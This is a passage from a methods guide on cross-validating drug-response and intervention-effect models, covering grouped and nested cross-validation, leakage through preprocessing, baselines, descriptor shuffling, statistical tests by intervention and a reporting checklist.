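            for each inner fold of the interventions in train:
                fit preprocessing and model on the rest of train
                record the error on the inner fold
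        choose the setting with the lowest average error
        refit preprocessing and model on all of train
        predict test once
    calculate the baselines from train and predict test
    save each prediction with its intervention, context and fold
```

"Preprocessing" includes every step that learns from the data, such as normalising measurements, filling in missing values and selecting features. A constructed example in *Model validation in machine learning* has 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. Selecting the features that best match the labels in all 60 cases and then cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3 percent. Repeating the selection within each training set gives 51.7 percent, about the same as guessing.

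Subtracting averages from the outcomes can cause the same problem. If researchers subtract each cell line's average response, they must calculate it from the training drugs alone. When DrEvalPy subtracts drug averages, it calculates them from the training fold only and uses the overall training mean for a new drug.

Early stopping, which ends a neural network's training when its error on validation data stops improving, is also a form of tuning. Bernett and colleagues set aside separate drugs for this purpose in their test on new drugs. Some programs instead split off validation data automatically during fitting, usually by individual measurement, so the same drugs appear in both the training and validation data. Stefanie Senger, in a 2026 post on the scikit-learn blog, points out that preprocessing done before the automatic split also causes a leak, because it has already used the validation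 data. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the validation interventions themselves and passing them to the program.

Nested tuning takes a lot of computation. With *K* outer folds, *k* inner folds and *c* candidate settings, each model needs *K*(*kc* + 1) fits. With 20 settings and five inner folds, leave-one-drug-out needs 1,212 fits for 12 drugs and 55,045 for the 545 drugs of CTRPv2. Using ten outer folds instead reduces the CTRPv2 total to 1,010. Using three inner folds, or trying a random sample of the settings, reduces the number of fits further without weakening the outer test.

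A model whose settings were all fixed in advance needs no inner loop. After the comparison, researchers can tune and train the chosen model on all the data, but the outer predictions remain the evidence for how well it works.

### The matching scikit-learn functions

| Design | Function |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-group-out | `LeaveOneGroupOut` |
| Grouped k-fold | `GroupKFold` |
| Grouped k-fold with similar class proportions in each fold | `StratifiedGroupKFold` |
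| Every possible set of P groups | `LeavePGroupsOut` |
| Repeated random sets of groups | `GroupShuffleSplit` |
| Folds fixed in advance | `PredefinedSplit` |
| Random split, for comparison | `KFold` with `shuffle=True` |

`train_test_split`, a common shortcut, cannot keep groups together. `KFold` can keep them together by accident, because it does not shuffle by default. If the file lists measurements drug by drug, the default setting holds out nearly whole drugs, and a researcher may mistake this for a random split.

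For nested tuning, both loops need the group labels. scikit-learn's *Metadata Routing* guide explains how to pass them through. The feature is still experimental and is off by default. With `drug` as the list of group labels, the code looks like this:

```
sklearn.set_config(enable_metadata_routing=True)
tuned = GridSearchCV(pipeline, settings,
                     cv=GroupKFold(n_splits=5),
                     scoring="neg_mean_squared_error")
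scores = cross_validate(tuned, X, y,
                        cv=LeaveOneGroupOut(),
                        scoring="neg_mean_squared_error",
                        params={"groups": drug})
```

The preprocessing steps belong inside `pipeline`, so that the program refits them in every round. The result is one score per left-out drug.

### Baselines for each test

A model should have to beat the best prediction that is possible without it. That prediction changes with the test.

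| Test | Strong simple baseline |
|---|---|
| Known drug, known cell line | Drug and cell-line averages combined |
| New drug, known cell line | Cell line's average over the training drugs |
| Known drug, new cell line | Drug's average in the same tissue |
| New drug, new cell line | Overall average, or tissue average if the tissue is known |
| New pair of known drugs or genes | Sum of the two separate effects |
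| Pair with one new drug | Effect of the known partner |
| Intervention already tested in other contexts | Average of its earlier results |

DrEvalPy's manual lists the average response for each combination of drug and tissue as its strongest baseline for new cell lines. If a comparison used only each drug's overall average, a complex model could therefore look better just because it recognises the tissue.

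Every comparison should also include a predictor of no effect, which returns the untreated outcome. This baseline is often weak, but it shows whether a model does better than assuming that the new intervention does nothing. Linear regression matched CellBox on the melanoma data by making that assumption. If scientists chose the test concentrations based on what they already knew about each drug, the highest concentration should also be a baseline.

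A simple trained model that uses the same descriptors, such as a penalised regression or a random forest, is also worth including. Researchers should tune it as carefully as the complex model, because otherwise the comparison may only show which model they tuned more carefully.

### Shuffling the descriptors

Beating the baselines does not show why a model works. To test whether it uses the descriptors, researchers can give each intervention another intervention's descriptors, then retune and retrain the model on the same folds.

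The shuffle must reassign descriptors by intervention, so that all measurements of a drug receive the same wrong descriptors. These still identify the drug but no longer describe it. If a model scores almost as well on a random split after this shuffle, it was mainly using the descriptors to identify drugs. Identification doesn't help with held-out interventions, so any advantage there that disappears after shuffling came from a real relation between descriptors and effects.

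Shuffling descriptors without retraining the model can overstate how much the descriptors help. The perfectly estimated F, for example, has an error of 3 on new interventions. If researchers shuffle only the test descriptors, F applies the right formula to the wrong drug and its error rises to 7. If they retrain F on many interventions with shuffled descriptors, it learns no relation, predicts roughly the overall mean, and has an error of about 5. The descriptors therefore reduce error by about 2, but the test without retraining would put the reduction at 4.

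The score after one shuffle of the descriptors can be high or low by chance, so researchers should repeat the shuffle. If the model scores at least as well with shuffled descriptors as with the true ones in *b* of *B* shuffles, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 shuffles. DrEvalPy automates the shuffling and can also replace descriptors with random numbers that have the same mean and standard deviation, which shows whether a model needs more than those two statistics.

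### How many independent comparisons are there?

Thousands of measurements on 12 drugs give at most 12 largely independent comparisons of how well two models perform on a new drug. The same model tends to do better across one drug's measurements, because they share whatever makes that drug easy or hard for each model to predict.

The simplest analysis therefore calculates one score per drug for each model and takes the difference. Suppose these 12 differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of their mean is 0.15/√12, or about 0.043, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 0.095 on either side of the mean. A gap of 0.004, like the one between regression and CellBox, would have an interval from −0.091 to 0.099, so we could not tell which model is better. With the same standard deviation, we would need about 5,400 drugs for the interval to exclude zero.

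Counting measurements as independent understates this uncertainty. Suppose the score is an error, each of 12 drugs has 1,000 measurements, and the difference between the models varies with a standard deviation of 0.15 between drugs and 1 between measurements of the same drug. The true standard error is 0.044. Treating all 12,000 measurements as independent gives 0.009, so a gap of 0.03 would look highly significant even though it is well within chance variation. More measurements of the same 12 drugs could not reduce the true standard error below 0.043.

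Taking differences drug by drug gives a more precise comparison because some drugs are hard for every model. If each model's score varies between drugs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.875, the differences have the standard deviation of 0.15 used here. Treating the two averages as if they came from different drugs would give a standard error of 0.12 instead of 0.043.

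Even 12 may overstate the number of independent scores, because each pair of drugs in the melanoma data appears in the test sets of both its members, so the scores share many measurements. If several drugs have the same target, the drug family is a better unit of analysis than the individual drug. If the model will also be used on new cell lines, the analysis must account for variation between cell lines too.

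### Tests and resampling by intervention

A paired t-test on the per-drug differences is the standard choice. A sign-flip test avoids assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution. If neither model is better, and each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing the signs at random shows how large an average difference could arise by chance. Twelve drugs have 4,096 possible sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0005. With five drugs it is 0.06, so the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

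Researchers can also use a bootstrap. They draw 12 drugs at random with replacement, keep all the measurements for each, and recalculate the difference between the models. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. The method also works for scores that are not simple averages, but with only 12 drugs and normally distributed differences, the interval is about 15 percent too narrow. Drawing individual measurements instead of drugs would make the interval far narrower and invalid.

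None of these methods accounts for the overlap between training sets. In leave-one-drug-out with 12 drugs, any two training sets share 10 of their 11 drugs, so an unusual drug influences almost every round. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the resulting variance based on the fold results is unbiased for every kind of data.

A common approximation, by Nadeau and Bengio, enlarges the standard error of *R* paired differences with standard deviation *s*:

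standard error = *s* × √(1/*R* + test size/training size)

*Model validation in machine learning* applies the corrected test to 50 differences from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, which have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.00006, and the corrected test gives 0.09. More repetitions shrink 1/*R* but not the second term, so they cannot make a comparison arbitrarily precise.

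With 12 drugs, each split trains on 11 and tests on 1, and the correction raises the standard error from 0.043 to 0.063. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits, so the corrected value is only a rough guide, but the uncorrected interval is probably too narrow.

The overlap does not matter when both models are already trained and the question is which of the two to use, because their differences in performance on new, unrelated drugs are independent. Such a test does not show that the same type of model would perform better again after training on other drugs.

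Bernett and colleagues used the ten folds as their units of analysis, which is far safer than using hundreds of thousands of drug and cell line pairs. According to DrEvalPy's manual, meaningful p-values require at least seven folds. Because the folds share training data, these p-values are also approximate.

### When future cases are a mixture

Many users will apply a model to both known and new interventions. If they know the likely proportions of each, they can take an average of the two test results weighted by those proportions. This works for scores that are average errors, such as mean squared error, but not for R² or correlation.

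Model M's expected squared errors, derived earlier, are 1.25 on known interventions and 5 on new ones. F's error is 3 on both. If a share *p* of future predictions concerns new interventions, M's average error is

1.25(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 1.25 + 3.75*p*

This equals 3 when *p* = 1.75/3.75, or about 47 percent. M is better overall below that share, and F is better above it.

| Share of new interventions | M | F | M for known, F for new |
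|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.63 | 3 | 1.43 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 3 | 1.78 |
| 47% | 3.01 | 3 | 2.07 |
| 70% | 3.88 | 3 | 2.48 |

As with models G and F earlier, using each model where it is stronger is better than using either one for everything.

Uncertainty in the test results makes the threshold uncertain too. If the held-out test shows only that F's advantage on new interventions is between 1 and 3, the threshold could be anywhere from 37 to 64 percent. The threshold also depends on how serious the errors are. If errors on new interventions are twice as serious as other errors, F becomes the better choice once new interventions exceed 30 percent.

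The share of new interventions must be measured by the number of predictions rather than the number of interventions, because a laboratory that adds one new drug to a screen of nine may make most of its predictions about the new one.

### What to report

Results from the two designs belong side by side, with the baselines and the use that each column applies to. For M and F, the table would be:

| | Random split | Interventions held out |
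|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Further results for interventions in the screen | Interventions with no results yet |
| M | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| F | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Overall mean | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If the random-split and held-out-intervention columns both come from complete cross-validation, they cover the same measurements, so their errors are directly comparable. Models should be tuned separately for each column, with a random inner split for the first and one grouped by intervention for the second. A size-matched control can show how much of any change comes from less training data.

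A complete report also includes the following:

- **Groups.** State what the groups are and how many interventions, contexts and measurements the data contain. "Ten-fold cross-validation" is not enough, because it does not tell readers what was new in each fold.
- **Exclusions.** List the interventions left out of the data, with the reasons, and say whether anyone made that decision after seeing results.
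- **Folds.** Publish which interventions were in each fold, and save every held-out prediction so that others can calculate different scores.
- **Fitting and tuning.** Say which data each step used, including normalisation, feature selection and early stopping. Give the settings tried for every model and baseline.
- **Earlier exposure.** Say whether pretraining data included results for the test interventions, or that this is unknown.
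- **Scores per intervention.** Show the difference between the models for each intervention, not just the average. An average gain may come from two drugs out of 12.
- **Similarity to training.** Give each test intervention's similarity to its nearest training intervention, and report errors separately for close and distant ones.
- **Descriptor control.** Report the scores after shuffling the descriptors and retraining, with the number of shuffles.
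- **Uncertainty.** Give an interval for the difference between models that treats interventions, or families of them, as the units. For neural networks, also show how much the scores change with the random starting values.
- **Use of the test set.** Say how many times anyone looked at the test results before settling on the final models. If those results led to a change in a model, its next test needs new interventions.
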